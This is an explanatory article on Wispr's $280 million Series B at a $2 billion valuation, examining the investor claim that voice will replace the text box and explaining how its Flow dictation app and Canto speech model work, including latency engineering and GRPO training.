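# Wispr's $2 billion funding round and the claim that voice will replace the text box

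## The funding round, the company and its product

Wispr, a company in San Francisco, makes Flow (also sold as Wispr Flow), a dictation app that turns speech into written text and inserts it wherever the cursor is. On 17 August 2026, Wispr announced that it had raised $280 million from investors at a valuation of $2 billion. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures led the round. In making the case for the investment, Menlo partner Matt Kraning argues that AI models have become good enough and that the weak point is now the text box, where people type what they want a model to do.

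That is a lot of money for an app that was less than two years old. The research firm Sacra points out in its profile of Wispr that Apple, Google and Microsoft already include free dictation in their systems.

### The terms of the round

Startups raise money in rounds, which are named roughly in order. Seed money pays for a first product, a Series A for finding customers, and a Series B, which Wispr raised in August, usually for expanding a product that already has customers. One investor, the lead, negotiates the share price with the company and normally contributes the largest sum. The others invest on the lead's terms. The valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. Wispr's investors paid $280 million for part of a company valued at $2 billion. The announcement doesn't specify whether the $2 billion includes the new money. If it does, they bought 14%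 of the company; if not, they bought a little over 12%.

Wispr's *Our Series B, and what it means for you* lists four returning investors besides Menlo, namely Notable Capital, NEA (New Enterprise Associates), Neo Ventures and 8VC, and five new ones, namely Acrew, Forerunner, Goodwater, Peak XV and PLUS Capital. VCCircle's *Peak XV, Together Fund join Wispr Flow’s $280 mn funding round* (2026), citing a company statement, adds MVP Ventures to the returning investors and Activate and Together Fund to the new ones. Dotson's *Wispr raises $280M to power up natural speech-to-text using AI* (2026) also names MVP Ventures and Together Fund, but not Activate.

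Twelve well-known athletes also invested: the gymnast Livvy Dunne, the snowboarder Shaun White, the American football players Dak Prescott, DK Metcalf, Joe Burrow and Kyle Hamilton, and the basketball players Aaron Gordon, Alex Caruso, Domantas Sabonis, Klay Thompson, Trae Young and Paul George. Wispr did not publish how much each invested. They probably help the company more through publicity than capital, and the announcement includes an endorsement from Sabonis, who dictates in several languages and invested through PLUS Capital.

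Wispr says the "first and largest part" of the round will go to research on getting dictated words right, including work on Canto, its own speech recognition model, which it previewed on the same day. It also wants to bring the results to every place where people talk or type, and to fund a research group, the Wispr Advanced Interfaces Lab, led by Ariya Rastrow, a founding member of the team behind Amazon's Alexa. Pulse 2.0's *Wispr Raises $280 Million At $2 Billion Valuation* instead lists hiring, a larger lab and new products. The two accounts are compatible, since research money goes largely to salaries, but neither gives a dollar amount for each use.

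### From silent speech to dictation

Before it turned to dictation, Wispr announced a wearable device that would let people control a computer by thought. The press release survives as AIwire's *Wispr AI Secures $4.6M to Build Thought-Powered Neural Interface* (2021). Wispr's founders, Tanay Kothari and Sahaj Garg, met in a Stanford dormitory on their first day of college, according to *Wispr talks its way to a $2 billion valuation* (Garfinkle, 2026), the Fortune report that broke the news of the round. Garfinkle and Wispr's later press releases date the company to 2021, but the early release gives 2020.

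Garg explained in the release that when people only think about moving a leg, the brain sends electrical signals to the leg's muscles. Sensors on the body can detect those signals, a technique known as electromyography. Silent speech applies this technique to talking. The wearer forms words without voicing them, and the device turns the signals into text or a synthetic voice.

In *Go with the Flow*, a memoir of the period, Kothari (2025) recalled making the original product silent because everyone would soon be talking to their devices, which could leave people without privacy and disturb those around them. In the 2021 release, Kothari had spoken of a coming move "away from keyboards and voice". Early backers shared the concern, and *Wispr AI* (Papadopoulos, Schoen and Worland, 2021) explained NEA's investment partly by how awkward it is to use a voice assistant in a busy public place. The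 company now sells talking aloud as the successor to typing, but it began by treating it as part of the problem. It has kept working on that problem since changing its product. The first version of Flow had a mode for whispering, and in late 2025 Wispr was still recruiting people to work on speech too quiet to hear.

Kothari says the team spent three years on the device, grew to 40 people and produced a working pair of headphones. But when they connected the headphones to ChatGPT, Siri and Alexa, the results were poor, because people's unspoken thoughts are rambling. The engineers then wrote software, called Project Flow, to turn the rambling into something a person could send. The software was at first an accessory to the hardware and later became the product.

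The Next Web's *Wispr raised $280mn at $2bn to argue the text box is finished* says of the wearables and silent speech, "Neither worked." But Kothari writes in the memoir that the device worked and had no buyers, and that the failures of two other AI gadgets, Humane's AI Pin and rabbit's pocket companion, persuaded the founders that consumers were not ready. Kothari, who built the headphones, gives no measurements of how well they performed, so we have only Kothari's word that they worked. The lack of demand is easier to believe, because Wispr had stopped all work on the hardware by 18 July 2024 and cut its staff from 40 to 5 later that month.

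Flow came out for Mac on 30 September 2024, after about six weeks of preparation. A Windows version followed. WeRSM's *Wispr Flow brings AI dictation to Android* dates the iPhone app to June 2025, and Wispr opened early access on Android on 23 February 2026 (Wispr, 2026). In August 2026 the company added a second product, Notetaker, which records, transcribes and summarizes meetings and identifies who said what. Sharma (2026) reported the addition on 5 August in *The AI dictation app everyone is talking about*.

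### The earlier rounds

The Series B was Wispr's sixth announced round, and it brought in more than three quarters of all the money the company has raised. The figures below come from Wispr's own announcements, except those for the 2022 round. *Wispr Raises $10M to Enable Thought-Controlled Computing* (Bowden, 2022) reported that round, which combined loans and share sales.

| Date | Round | Amount | Lead investor | Total raised by then |
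|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Seed | $4.6 million | NEA and 8VC | $4.6 million |
| October 2022 | Seed II | $10 million | Investors included Neo, MVP Ventures and Triple Point Capital | $14.6 million |
| September 2024 | Launch of Flow | $12 million | Matt Kraning | $26 million |
| June 2025 | Series A | $30 million | Menlo Ventures | $56 million |
| November 2025 | Series A extension | $25 million | Notable Capital | $81 million |
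| August 2026 | Series B | $280 million | Menlo Ventures | $361 million |

Kraning introduced the founders to NEA in 2021. He led the $12 million investment that Wispr announced in September 2024, while still an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks. By the following summer he was a partner at Menlo, and Wispr (2025) announced that he had led the Series A and would join the board. When Menlo led the round that set the $2 billion price, it already owned shares and Kraning had backed the founders for years. The price is therefore weaker evidence of the company's value than one set by a new investor, although the new investors in the round did accept it.

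Sources disagree about which round came before the Series B and who led it. The Next Web writes that Menlo led "the last one too", but the company's own announcement, Kothari's *Wispr Raises new funding, to Build the Voice OS* (2025), names Notable Capital as the lead of the $25 million round of 20 November 2025, and Sacra agrees. A release carried in Venture Capital Access Online's *Wispr Raises $25M To Build Its Voice Operating System* (2025) calls the November money an extension of the Series A. Menlo led the original Series A, so The Next Web may have counted the two as a single round.

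Sources also disagree about when Wispr had last raised capital. Garfinkle wrote in August 2026 that it was "just six months ago", and Pulse 2.0 also gives six months, but Reuters, as relayed by Outlook Business, gave nine. Nine months is correct to within three days, counting from 20 November to 17 August. There was no February round that could explain the six-month figure, because the $81 million raised by November and the $280 million raised in August add up to Wispr's stated total of $361 million.

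It is unclear where the six months came from. It may be loose dating, since Wispr's posts are also inconsistent about the Series A, which the August announcement puts in May 2025 and the November one implies was in July. It was probably in June, the date Sacra gives, because the Series A post says the iPhone app had come out "earlier this month" and WeRSM places that release in June. Or somebody may have counted from November to the time when the new terms took shape. On 15 May 2026, *Wispr AI's Remarkable Growth and Funding Potential* (Miller, 2026) reported that Wispr was negotiating a $260 million round at a valuation of about $2 billion, with Menlo expected to lead and the details still open. The final round was $20 million larger, at the same valuation. If the parties did settle the price in May, it does not reflect the company's growth in the three months before the announcement.

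The November round valued Wispr at $700 million. According to Sacra, this was a post-money figure, so it included the $25 million raised in that round. The valuation has nearly tripled in nine months, as reported, but part of the increase is the new cash. If the $2 billion is also post-money, the new investors valued the business without that cash at $1.72 billion, about two and a half times the November figure.

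### What a user does and sees

To use Flow on a Mac, a person clicks into any text field, holds down the Fn key, talks, and releases the key. The finished text appears at the cursor, within 0.7 seconds of the last word according to Sacra. Windows has its own key combination. On an iPhone, Flow is an extra keyboard, and on Android it is a small floating bubble that the user presses while speaking. Flow also tidies what the user says. In Wispr's example from 2024, a user says "Hey let's meet at 5pm, actually let's do 6pm" and gets a message proposing only 6pm. The user can also highlight existing text and give a spoken instruction such as "make this more concise". Names and technical terms go into a personal dictionary, so a correction on one device carries over to the others.

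This takes two steps. First, speech recognition software turns recorded speech into a sequence of words. Then a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, cleans up the text by removing filler words such as "um", applying the speaker's self-corrections, and adding punctuation and layout. Either step can introduce errors. The speech recognition software may transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty", or it may transcribe everything correctly and the language model may then delete a phrase the speaker meant to keep.

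The usual yardstick for the first step is the word error rate. A person writes out a correct transcript, and a program compares the recognizer's output with it and counts three sorts of mistake: words the recognizer replaced with others (substitutions, S), words it left out (deletions, D) and words it added (insertions, I). With N for the number of words in the correct transcript,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

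Suppose someone says "Please send the revised budget to Anna before noon tomorrow", which is ten words, and the software produces "Please send me the revised budget to Hannah before tomorrow". It has inserted "me", substituted "Hannah" for "Anna" and left out "noon". Three mistakes against ten spoken words give a word error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because a recognizer can insert any number of extra words.

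The formula gives every mistake the same weight. In the example, the stray "me" and the missing "noon" each add ten percentage points, although the first is minor and the second changes the deadline. A message with a low word error rate can therefore still be unsafe to send, and a middling rate may come from errors that hardly matter.

Cleanup causes a more awkward problem, because word error rate can mislead badly for finished text unless the reference transcript has been cleaned up in the same way. A word-for-word transcript of Wispr's sentence about the meeting has nine words, and the text the user wants ("Hey, let's meet at 6pm") has five. Measured against that transcript, the ideal result has four deletions and a word error rate of 44%. The measure suits a recognizer's raw output, and Wispr's *Canto* (2026) uses it that way to compare the company's model with those of its rivals.

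Internally, Wispr tracks a different measure, which it calls the zero edit rate. This is the share of what a user dictates that needs no correction. It is closer to what users care about because it covers both recognition and cleanup. It is also much harder for outsiders to check, since calculating it requires a record of what users changed after the text appeared.

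## The argument that the text box will disappear

On the day Wispr announced its Series B, Matt Kraning published an essay explaining why Menlo had led the round. In a passage that The Next Web quotes, Kraning wrote that the leading AI labs had produced superhuman intelligences but not "delightful and effective human interfaces". Kraning made the same case to Garfinkle by email and in a press statement that Pulse 2.0 printed. Together the statements make an argument with four premises:

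1. AI models are now capable enough. The labs have "mostly solved intelligence".
2. Ordinary people still struggle to tell a model what they want.
3. Typing is the obstacle. Having to type into a text box is "a tax on thought".
4. Dictation is the way into a larger market. People pay to avoid typing, so a company that starts with dictation can go on to compete with software for managing work and meetings, and in the end with the box where people type their requests to any AI model.

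Kraning concludes that the bottleneck in AI has moved from the model to the interface and that Wispr is building "what comes after the text box".

### Is typing the obstacle?

The argument requires only that models can do more for people than people manage to get out of them, so the models need not be superhuman. Many designers believe this gap exists, and Big Medium's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* likewise describes AI's capability as exceeding its accessibility.

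Blaming the keyboard is harder to justify. Dodds's *AI beyond the chat interface* cites a study in which more than half of Americans scored at Level 2 or lower on a five-level literacy scale, and infers that they are unlikely to get full value from typed chat. Speaking could help many of them. But Dodds also describes a "blank screen problem", the difficulty of coming up with a request in an open-ended chat, and names Alexa, Siri and Google Home, which didn't require typing, as the closest precedent.

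*Advancing HCI* (Nandi, 2026), by an engineer at Wispr, describes a problem much wider than typing. Before people can say what they mean, they have to decide whether it is a text or an email, and which app, tab and text box it belongs in. Sometimes the easiest way to explain an idea is to point at something on the screen, which today means taking a screenshot, drawing on it and pasting it into a message. Vivek Haldar, who built a tool for keeping track of AI agents, says the agents do so much work that the user has difficulty reconstructing afterwards what they accomplished. Faster input does not solve that problem and could make it worse.

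Wispr treats dictation as the first step in a larger plan because of its experience with an earlier product. In *The Master Plan*, Garg (2026) recalls that the team first built an assistant that could book a dinner and send the calendar invitation from one spoken sentence. It worked, but Garg wanted that kind of help only once every few weeks, and colleagues tested the assistant but never really used it. Dictation was the first thing that changed their habits. The plan now has three phases: reliable voice input, spoken commands that get things done, and wearable devices.

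This is a good reason to start with dictation, but it is much weaker evidence that people who dictate will go on to hand over tasks by voice. The only people who had tried both, at Wispr, rarely wanted to hand over tasks that way, and Garg wrote in March 2026 that the work on voice actions was "in its earliest days". The plan's market estimate is also generous. It puts annual revenue at $40 billion, from a billion daily users paying an average of about $40 a year. The plan begins with the claim that eight billion people type every day, which is roughly the world's entire population, including infants.

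### Three claims in one slogan

In June 2025, when Menlo led the Series A, Kraning predicted the end of the keyboard. Menlo Ventures' *Why We’re Betting Wispr Will Kill the Keyboard* (2025) says that people still give instructions to computers with a tool designed more than 150 years ago, and that smartphones have made typing slower. Fourteen months later, the prediction was that the text box would disappear. These predictions are different, though easily confused, because a keyboard is only one way to fill a text box.

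The claim that voice will replace the text box may mean that people will speak into text boxes instead of typing, that text boxes will disappear, or that an independent company will profit from the change. Any of these could happen without the others. For instance, if people dictated everything using software that came free with their phones, typing would decline and Wispr would earn nothing.

Flow's growth is evidence that people will speak instead of typing, because its users already do, but not that the text box will disappear. Without text boxes, Flow would have nowhere to put its text. The partners at Acrew, one of its investors, praise Flow for working everywhere people already type.

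Dictation may prolong the life of the text box by making it less of a nuisance. In *Wispr Flow* (2026), the blogger nurguteszeug describes long sessions with an AI agent that would ask a question and offer three options, none of them quite right. Explaining what was wanted took five typed sentences, so the blogger pressed A. With Flow, the blogger speaks the explanation, and it appears in the text box as clean prose. This is only one enthusiastic user's account, but people plausibly give fuller instructions when doing so takes less effort, which makes the text box more useful.

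In a 2026 conference talk, as reported by AI Engineer, Ted Johnson of JoinIn AI distinguishes between the channel that carries a person's intent, the range of meaning an interface lets the person express, and the protocol, meaning the rules of the exchange. Flow changes the channel from keyboard to microphone and perhaps encourages people to express more, but the protocol stays the same. The user still composes a request, sends it, waits, reads the answer, and rephrases the request if the answer is wrong.

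Whether an independent company will profit depends on competition. Kraning argues in the essay that almost nobody uses free dictation, which has existed for a decade, because a feature can only transcribe and it takes a company to build something that acts on intent. Apple and Google are also companies, so this can only be a point about focus. Garg makes that point better by noting that operating systems come with free text editors, yet people who edit text all day pay for more specialized ones.

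Flow runs on systems that Apple, Google and Microsoft control, and any of them could restrict Flow's access or favor a feature of its own. Garg calls full dependence on them "an existential risk" for a company that wants a billion users, and presents Wispr's planned hardware partly as a way to avoid it.

Kraning's firm, Menlo Ventures, owns stakes in both Wispr and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Dina (2026), in *Menlo Ventures $3bn fund*, put the Anthropic stake at about $14 billion, seven times the value of Wispr itself. Menlo also runs a $100 million fund in partnership with Anthropic. The claim that the labs have solved intelligence and Wispr supplies the missing interface makes both investments look good. But Anthropic is also working on voice input, and Menlo stands to gain whichever company wins the customer. Its investment in Wispr may therefore be partly a hedge, which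 makes it weaker evidence that an independent company will win.

### Acrew's version: the trouble is editing

Acrew's partners make a narrower argument that is easier to test. In *Why We Backed Wispr*, Rosenthal, Kolodny and colleagues write that the speech recognition industry spent a decade improving transcript accuracy, which they consider the wrong measure because people judge a dictated message by whether it is ready to send. A flawless transcript of someone's false starts and corrections still needs editing, so Acrew expects voice to become the default when people no longer have to edit what they dictate.

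Kraning's 2025 essay includes some arithmetic that supports this. Suppose a recognizer gets each word right 98% of the time, and its mistakes fall at random. The chance that a message of 80 words contains no mistakes is then

0.98^80 ≈ 0.20

so four messages in five need a correction. For four in five to come out clean, the recognizer would have to get about 99.7% of the words right. Real mistakes cluster in noisy recordings and difficult names, so somewhat more messages would be clean than the formula predicts. Still, an accuracy that sounds excellent can leave most messages needing a repair. Forerunner Ventures' *Investing in Wispr* gives the practical consequence: if you have to type anyway to clean up a message, there is little point in dictating it.

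Acrew's partners divide edits into those that correct words the software misheard and those that correct things it should have worked out from context, such as who the message is for. They assert that Flow has already solved the context problem, but give no measurement. They also leave out the edits people often make because they see a sentence and no longer want to say it, which no improvement in the software will remove.

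Even if Acrew is right, the text box remains, because the purpose of removing the edits is to let the text go straight into it.

### Speech in, a screen out

Ariya Rastrow, Wispr's chief scientist, proposes a step that could remove some text boxes. In the July 2026 post introducing Wispr's research lab, Rastrow, who helped build Alexa, writes that ten years after its launch people still used voice assistants mainly for weather, music, timers, reminders and news. Rastrow writes that the assistants were held back because they recognized what people literally said but failed to work out what they wanted. Rastrow believes today's large AI models have largely solved that problem.

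Most voice systems still chain together software that turns speech into text, a model that writes a reply, and more software that reads the reply aloud. Rastrow considers this the wrong design for the next decade because the meaning of a request depends on things that aren't in the audio, including the document the person is editing and what they were doing before, and because a spoken or written reply is often the wrong form for the answer. Rastrow's alternative is "Voice to UI, not voice to voice", where UI stands for user interface. The person speaks, and the system responds with whatever suits the task, which might be a sentence, a completed action or a screen generated on the spot. Menlo calls this "voice-to-outcome".

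Rastrow's main example is an engineer dealing with a latency spike, a sudden rise in the time a piece of live software takes to respond. Today the engineer would open the dashboards, the logs, the incident reports and the internal documentation separately, and look for a connection. In Rastrow's version the engineer asks aloud to see what changed in the last 24 hours that could explain the spike. The system then

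1. gathers measurements from the running software,
2. finds the recent changes to the code,
3. matches the logs and alerts against them, and
4. builds a workspace with a timeline of new releases next to graphs of the delay, the related alerts highlighted, and the suspected causes ranked by confidence.

The engineer can expand any suspect to see the evidence for it.

This would save a lot of work, but very little of the saving comes from speech. At the speaking and typing speeds given in *Voice is the Gateway Drug to Next-Gen AI* (Crook, 2026), saying the 15-word request takes about eight seconds less than typing it. The other steps might save the engineer half an hour, and they would work just as well from a typed request. Ethan Mollick, quoted by Big Medium, also expects AI to generate the right interface for each moment, and his prediction doesn't depend on voice.

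Rastrow offers the example as something to imagine, not as a product. Its difficult parts also have little to do with how the engineer enters the request. The system needs access to the engineer's screen to identify which spike "this" refers to, and permission to read the code, logs and alerts. It has to rank the causes well, because an engineer who trusts the list may spend an hour on the wrong cause while the real one is missing from it.

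Rastrow wants a layer above all the models that sends each task to the best one. This is hard to reconcile with Garg's plan. In March, Garg criticized general-purpose assistants for doing a little of everything badly and promised to solve one specific problem at a time. Rastrow's layer would also make Anthropic one supplier among several, which is an odd thing for Menlo to finance.

Garg's own example is more modest and more likely to happen soon. Many Flow users dictate a draft into ChatGPT, ask it to improve the writing, then copy the result and paste it where they wanted it. Wispr could rewrite the draft in place, so users would no longer need ChatGPT's text box for this, though they would still need the one that holds the finished message.

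### Objections to voice

The main objections to voice would remain even if speech recognition improved. After trying the Moto 360 smartwatch, Sam Lessin argued in The Information that voice would not be the future of interface design, even as the technology improved, because he thought speaking was not a great way to interact with the world.

Pointing is often more precise than speaking. Choosing one bar on a graph takes a single click, while describing it takes a sentence that the software may misunderstand. Pike (2026), in *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, likes talking to AI but expects that people will always need clicks and drags as well. Smashing Magazine's *When Words Cannot Describe* (2024) warns that typed chat, too, is harder to use, more expensive and less secure than a graphical interface for some tasks. Wispr's leaders have in effect conceded that voice needs to be combined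 with pointing, which is a much stronger position than defending voice alone. Garg wants to build a ring with a touchpad for moving a cursor and clicking, and Rastrow's debugging workspace would be useless without some way to select things in it.

Another problem is that other people can hear, which is why Wispr's founders began working on silent speech. Confidentiality or manners may keep users from speaking, and Acrew's partners admit that their own whispering in the office "looks a little ridiculous". Garg's answer is again the ring, into which a person could murmur on a train or in a meeting, but Garg also writes that the need for a wearable "doesn't exist yet". Garg recalls that while developing the silent-speech device, team members didn't want to use voice even in a closed room, which suggests that privacy was only part of the problem. Good dictation changed their minds, so the reluctance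 can be overcome, at least among people who build voice software.

A deeper objection is that typing helps people think. Someone who writes a sentence, deletes half of it and tries again is often working out what they mean, and someone who talks without stopping may skip that work. Crook counters that the keyboard makes people compress their thoughts before they enter them, so they type the conclusion and leave out the question, the guess and the evidence that led to it. In Crook's view, speech keeps those steps in and a modern AI model can use them as context, which makes the rambling that ruined earlier voice products an advantage.

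Crook's reply is persuasive for instructions to an AI model, but less so for an email to a colleague, who would mind reading five untidy paragraphs. It also fits Flow imperfectly, since Flow's selling point is that it tidies speech up. Cutting "um" and abandoned half-sentences probably removes nothing the model needs, but heavier editing could strip out the hesitation and reasoning that Crook values. Even an unedited transcript loses tone. Pike notes that a spoken "okay" can express agreement, doubt or irritation, but a transcript shows the same word each time. For a model to detect the difference, it has to receive speech that hasn't first been converted into text, as Rastrow proposes. Speech also adds ambiguity, which Garg discusses in SE Radio's *Sahaj Garg on Designing for Ambiguity in Human Input*.

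The last difficulty is that people read faster than they listen, and they can't skim a spoken answer as they can a page. Pike adopts the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's formula of voice in and visuals out, because people prefer to give information by speaking and receive it by looking. Rastrow's design already follows this formula.

There is also a technical reason to show the answer on a screen instead of speaking it. Pike explains that a fluid spoken conversation, in which either side can interrupt, requires a response within about 200 milliseconds, so developers generally use small, fast models that give poorer answers. People will wait about a second for something to appear on a screen, which gives the model five times as long to work. A screen also keeps a record, and Crook concedes that the lack of one is a problem when a model has made something up and the user wants to check exactly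 what it told them.

### The forecast that the input box would go in 2026

In December 2025, Marc Andrusko, a partner at the rival venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), wrote in a16z's *Big Ideas 2026 Part 2* that 2026 "marks the death of the prompt box for mainstream users". He expected this to come from AI apps that watch what people are doing and propose actions without being asked, rather than from dictation. A sales program would draft the follow-up email as soon as a call ended, and the user would only have to approve it.

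Andrusko repeated the prediction in *Big Ideas 2026* (Zhang, Wang and Andrusko, 2025), a podcast that a16z posted on 22 December. In the machine-translated transcript in Wallstreetcn's *a16z "Three Predictions for AI Agents in 2026"* (2025), Andrusko expects the input box to disappear "as the primary user interface" for AI applications, with far fewer prompts. The written forecast was for "zero visible prompting". The softer podcast version, which Crook quotes, leaves room for text boxes to survive in a smaller role.

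Neither prediction came true. Crook wrote in August 2026 that "the input box is not gone", but that developers no longer design their products around it. Crook gives no figures for the claim about developers, and works at Betaworks, an investor in a company that makes a voice-operated ring. Ten days after Crook wrote this, Wispr's investors put $280 million into a product whose only function is to enter text in input boxes.

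Andrusko may have been wrong only about the date. If so, Wispr may not benefit, because an app that acts without a prompt needs neither a keyboard nor a microphone. On the same podcast, Stephenie Zhang, another a16z partner, described something close to Rastrow's latency example. Zhang said that when software fails, AI systems already read the measurements and post their hypotheses to the engineers in Slack, a workplace chat app. The engineers don't have to speak or type a request, and they can reply in Slack's text box.

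## How Flow turns speech into finished text and what data it uses

Flow records speech on the user's computer or phone and sends the recording to servers in the United States, along with the name of the app in use and often some text from the screen. The servers turn the speech into finished text, using the screen text to make it more accurate, and Flow pastes the result at the cursor.

### From key press to pasted text

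Suppose someone on a Mac is messaging a friend in WhatsApp. They click in the message box, hold down the Fn key and say, "Hi Laurent, let's have dinner at seven, actually eight tonight." The example is invented, but the steps below follow Wispr's documentation.

Flow runs a small program in the background that detects when the user presses the shortcut. According to Wispr's *Trusted by security leaders*, this program doesn't log what people type, and on computers and Android phones Flow records only while the user is dictating. On an iPhone, a feature called background Flow keeps the microphone recording between dictations so that the user doesn't have to switch apps each time, but Flow transcribes nothing until the user presses the button.

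When the user starts talking, the Mac streams encrypted audio to Wispr. It also sends the user's languages, writing styles and dictionary words, along with the name of the app, which Flow classifies as personal messaging. By default, it adds relevant text from the conversation, which here includes Laurent's name.

The name matters because "Lauren" and "Laurent" are nearly impossible to tell apart in a short recording. *Fundamental Challenges and Promising Directions in Speech Recognition Research* (Garg, 2025) uses this pair to argue that software can't always identify the right word from sound alone. The recognizer can pick "Laurent" by using the rest of the conversation, but it still produces a word-for-word transcript that includes both "seven" and "eight".

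Next, a language model removes "seven, actually", using a feature Wispr calls Backtrack. According to Wispr's *How do I use Smart Formatting & Backtrack*, the model considers the whole dictation. It needs that context because "actually" often doesn't signal a correction. The model should leave "I actually enjoyed the movie" unchanged, and Wispr wants it to keep the words when it can't tell whether the speaker was correcting something.

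The text then returns to the Mac, where Flow matches its capitalization and spacing to any text already in the box. Because this is a short message in a chat app, Flow also drops the final period, unless the user has chosen a style that keeps it. Flow then inserts "Hi Laurent, let's have dinner at eight tonight" at the cursor and saves a copy on the Mac.

If the cleanup fails, Flow pastes the word-for-word transcript instead, so both times would appear in the text. Errors in a completed cleanup are harder to notice. Wispr warns that Flow can remove meaningful words as filler, such as a leading "so" or a deliberate repetition. Computer users can recover the original from their history. They can also choose among three levels of cleanup: none, light (the default, which fixes filler words and grammar) and medium (which also edits for clarity and brevity). Android users can't turn cleanup off.

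In SE Radio's *Sahaj Garg on Low Latency AI* (2026), Garg explained that Wispr strictly requires the cleaned-up text to be about as long as the input, because people don't want software deciding what they should say. This catches a model that adds sentences, but not one that keeps the wrong time when a speaker changes dinner from "seven" to "eight", since the two words are the same length.

On a computer, Flow skips the cleanup when the user dictates into an AI app. This addresses much of the worry that cleanup removes hesitation and reasoning an AI model could have used. It also means the feature Wispr promotes most is off in the text boxes Kraning most wants to replace.

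### The race to finish in 0.7 seconds

In *Technical Challenges Behind Flow* (2025), Garg writes that users will wait at most 700 milliseconds after they stop speaking. Recognition, cleanup and the network each get 200 milliseconds, which leaves 100 to spare. Garg told SE Radio that users judge speed by their worst experiences. When someone complains that Flow is slow, Wispr usually finds one or two slow dictations among many fast ones, so it focuses on the slowest 1% of dictations.

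Published measurements differ on whether Flow meets the target. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for Wispr, reports that recognition and cleanup together take less than 700 milliseconds in 99% of cases. *Building a Voice Model for Code*, by Wispr's competitor Aqua Voice, reports a delay of 1,399 milliseconds for Flow and 965 for Aqua's own app, using clips shorter than 30 seconds on a powerful MacBook Pro. Both companies had a commercial interest in the results. They may also have measured different things, because Aqua counted all the time from the end of speech to the appearance of text, while Baseten's description starts with the speech models and may leave out the network. Garg's target includes the network, so Flow missed it by a wide margin in Aqua's test.

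Distance uses up part of the time allowed for the network. Delhi is about 12,000 kilometers from Northern Virginia, Wispr's main server region. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second, so the round trip takes at least 120 milliseconds, more than half the allowance, even without congestion. Distance has also caused delays within the United States. Garg recalled a day when every response took 300 to 400 milliseconds longer. The engineers found that their system was processing the audio in California and then sending the transcript to the Midwest for cleanup.

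Wispr saved the most time on the cleanup itself. A language model normally produces text one word at a time. But cleaned-up text is mostly identical to the transcript, so Wispr's software predicts that the next several words will stay the same and has the model check them all at once. In the dinner message, the prediction is right for "Hi Laurent, let's have dinner at" and wrong at "seven", where the model has to generate the word itself. This technique, called speculative decoding, cut the cleanup time by more than half in many cases. Wispr used the time it saved to run a third and a fourth model. It also keeps moving to larger models within the same time limit because, as Garg points out, correcting a mistake takes the user far longer than waiting for a better transcript.

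### Why Wispr built its own recognizer

Until this year, Flow relied on an ensemble, a group of speech recognition models it could choose from. *Why supporting 100 languages is hard* (Garg, 2026) explains that standard models did poorly in languages such as Hindi, Marathi, Thai and Tamil, so Flow used the most accurate model for each language. This cut errors by more than half in Wispr's internal tests. Flow also compared several transcriptions of the same recording and kept the most likely one, so that it wouldn't mistake accented English for German.

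An ensemble can't fix a mistake that all its members make. In September 2025, Garg wrote that newer models had reduced English word error rates from 3% to 2%, yet had "hardly made a dent" in Wispr's collection of difficult recordings. In one of these, Flow turned a whispered "spurious background" into "Spuria's background", because whispering removes the vocal cord vibration that distinguishes a "z" from an "s". Garg also cites a doctor who dictated that a patient takes 900 milligrams of gabapentin three times a day, which the software transcribed as "903 times a day". Both readings fit the sounds, so rejecting the second requires knowing how often a patient could plausibly take a drug.

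Garg's solution was to give the recognizer the kinds of information people use: the text in the app, the subjects and names the speaker often mentions, and a numerical description of the speaker's voice. This is hard to do well with a model someone else designed. When Wispr previewed Canto in August 2026, it gave two more reasons for building its own model: most models learn from clean recordings made in quiet rooms, and they handle one language at a time, while roughly half the world switches between languages in an ordinary day.

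Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, shows why that is difficult. People usually write Hindi in the Devanagari script, but they expect Hinglish in the Roman alphabet, so "what are you doing?" should appear as "tum kya kar rahe ho". A recognizer can identify every word correctly and still produce text the user can't send because it is in the wrong script. The cleanup also has to handle both languages. In "Dinner saat baje, nahi, aath baje" ("Dinner at seven, no, at eight"), the Hindi word "nahi" signals the correction.

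By January, Flow could write Hinglish in Roman script, though Garg still described the work on mixed languages as experimental. Wispr promised that Canto would handle them better. Canto had the lowest error rate on everyday dictation in the tests Wispr published in September, but those tests were in English, so they don't show whether it improved on mixed languages.

### How Wispr trained Canto

Canto began as a model that had already learned from millions of hours of speech and text. Wispr then trained it in two stages.

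The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses recordings paired with correct transcripts. The model predicts each transcript one word at a time, and training adjusts it whenever it gives the correct next word too low a probability. This teaches the model to transcribe, but during training it always continues from the correct earlier words. In real use it continues from the words it has already produced, so an early mistake can lead to others.

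The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete transcripts and learns from their scores. Wispr uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each recording, the model produces several candidate transcripts, and a program scores each against a correct reference. The score is the reward. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group, and the result, called the advantage, determines whether the training makes that candidate more or less likely. In the usual form of GRPO,

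advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model produces four candidates for the ten-word dinner message, and the reward is one minus the word error rate. Wispr's own scoring may differ.

| Candidate transcript | Mistakes | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Laurent let's have dinner at seven actually eight tonight | 0 | 1.0 | +1.4 |
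| Hi Lauren let's have dinner at seven actually eight tonight | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hi Laurent let's have dinner at seven actually ate tonight | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hi Lauren let's have dinner at seven actually ate tonight | 2 | 0.8 | −1.4 |

The average reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. The first transcript is 0.1 above the average, so its advantage is 0.1 / 0.07, or about 1.4. Training makes the first transcript more likely and the last one less likely. The two in the middle have no direct effect.

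Only differences within the group affect training, so a recording would contribute nothing if all four candidates were perfect or all four made the same mistake. The most useful recordings are therefore those on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the method probably suits noisy or whispered speech. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 would produce exactly the same advantages as those in the table, even though the candidates are almost equally good.

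This reward is based on the word error rate, so the errors "Lauren" and "ate" lower it equally. A candidate that left out "seven actually" would score only 0.8, because removing those words is left to the cleanup model.

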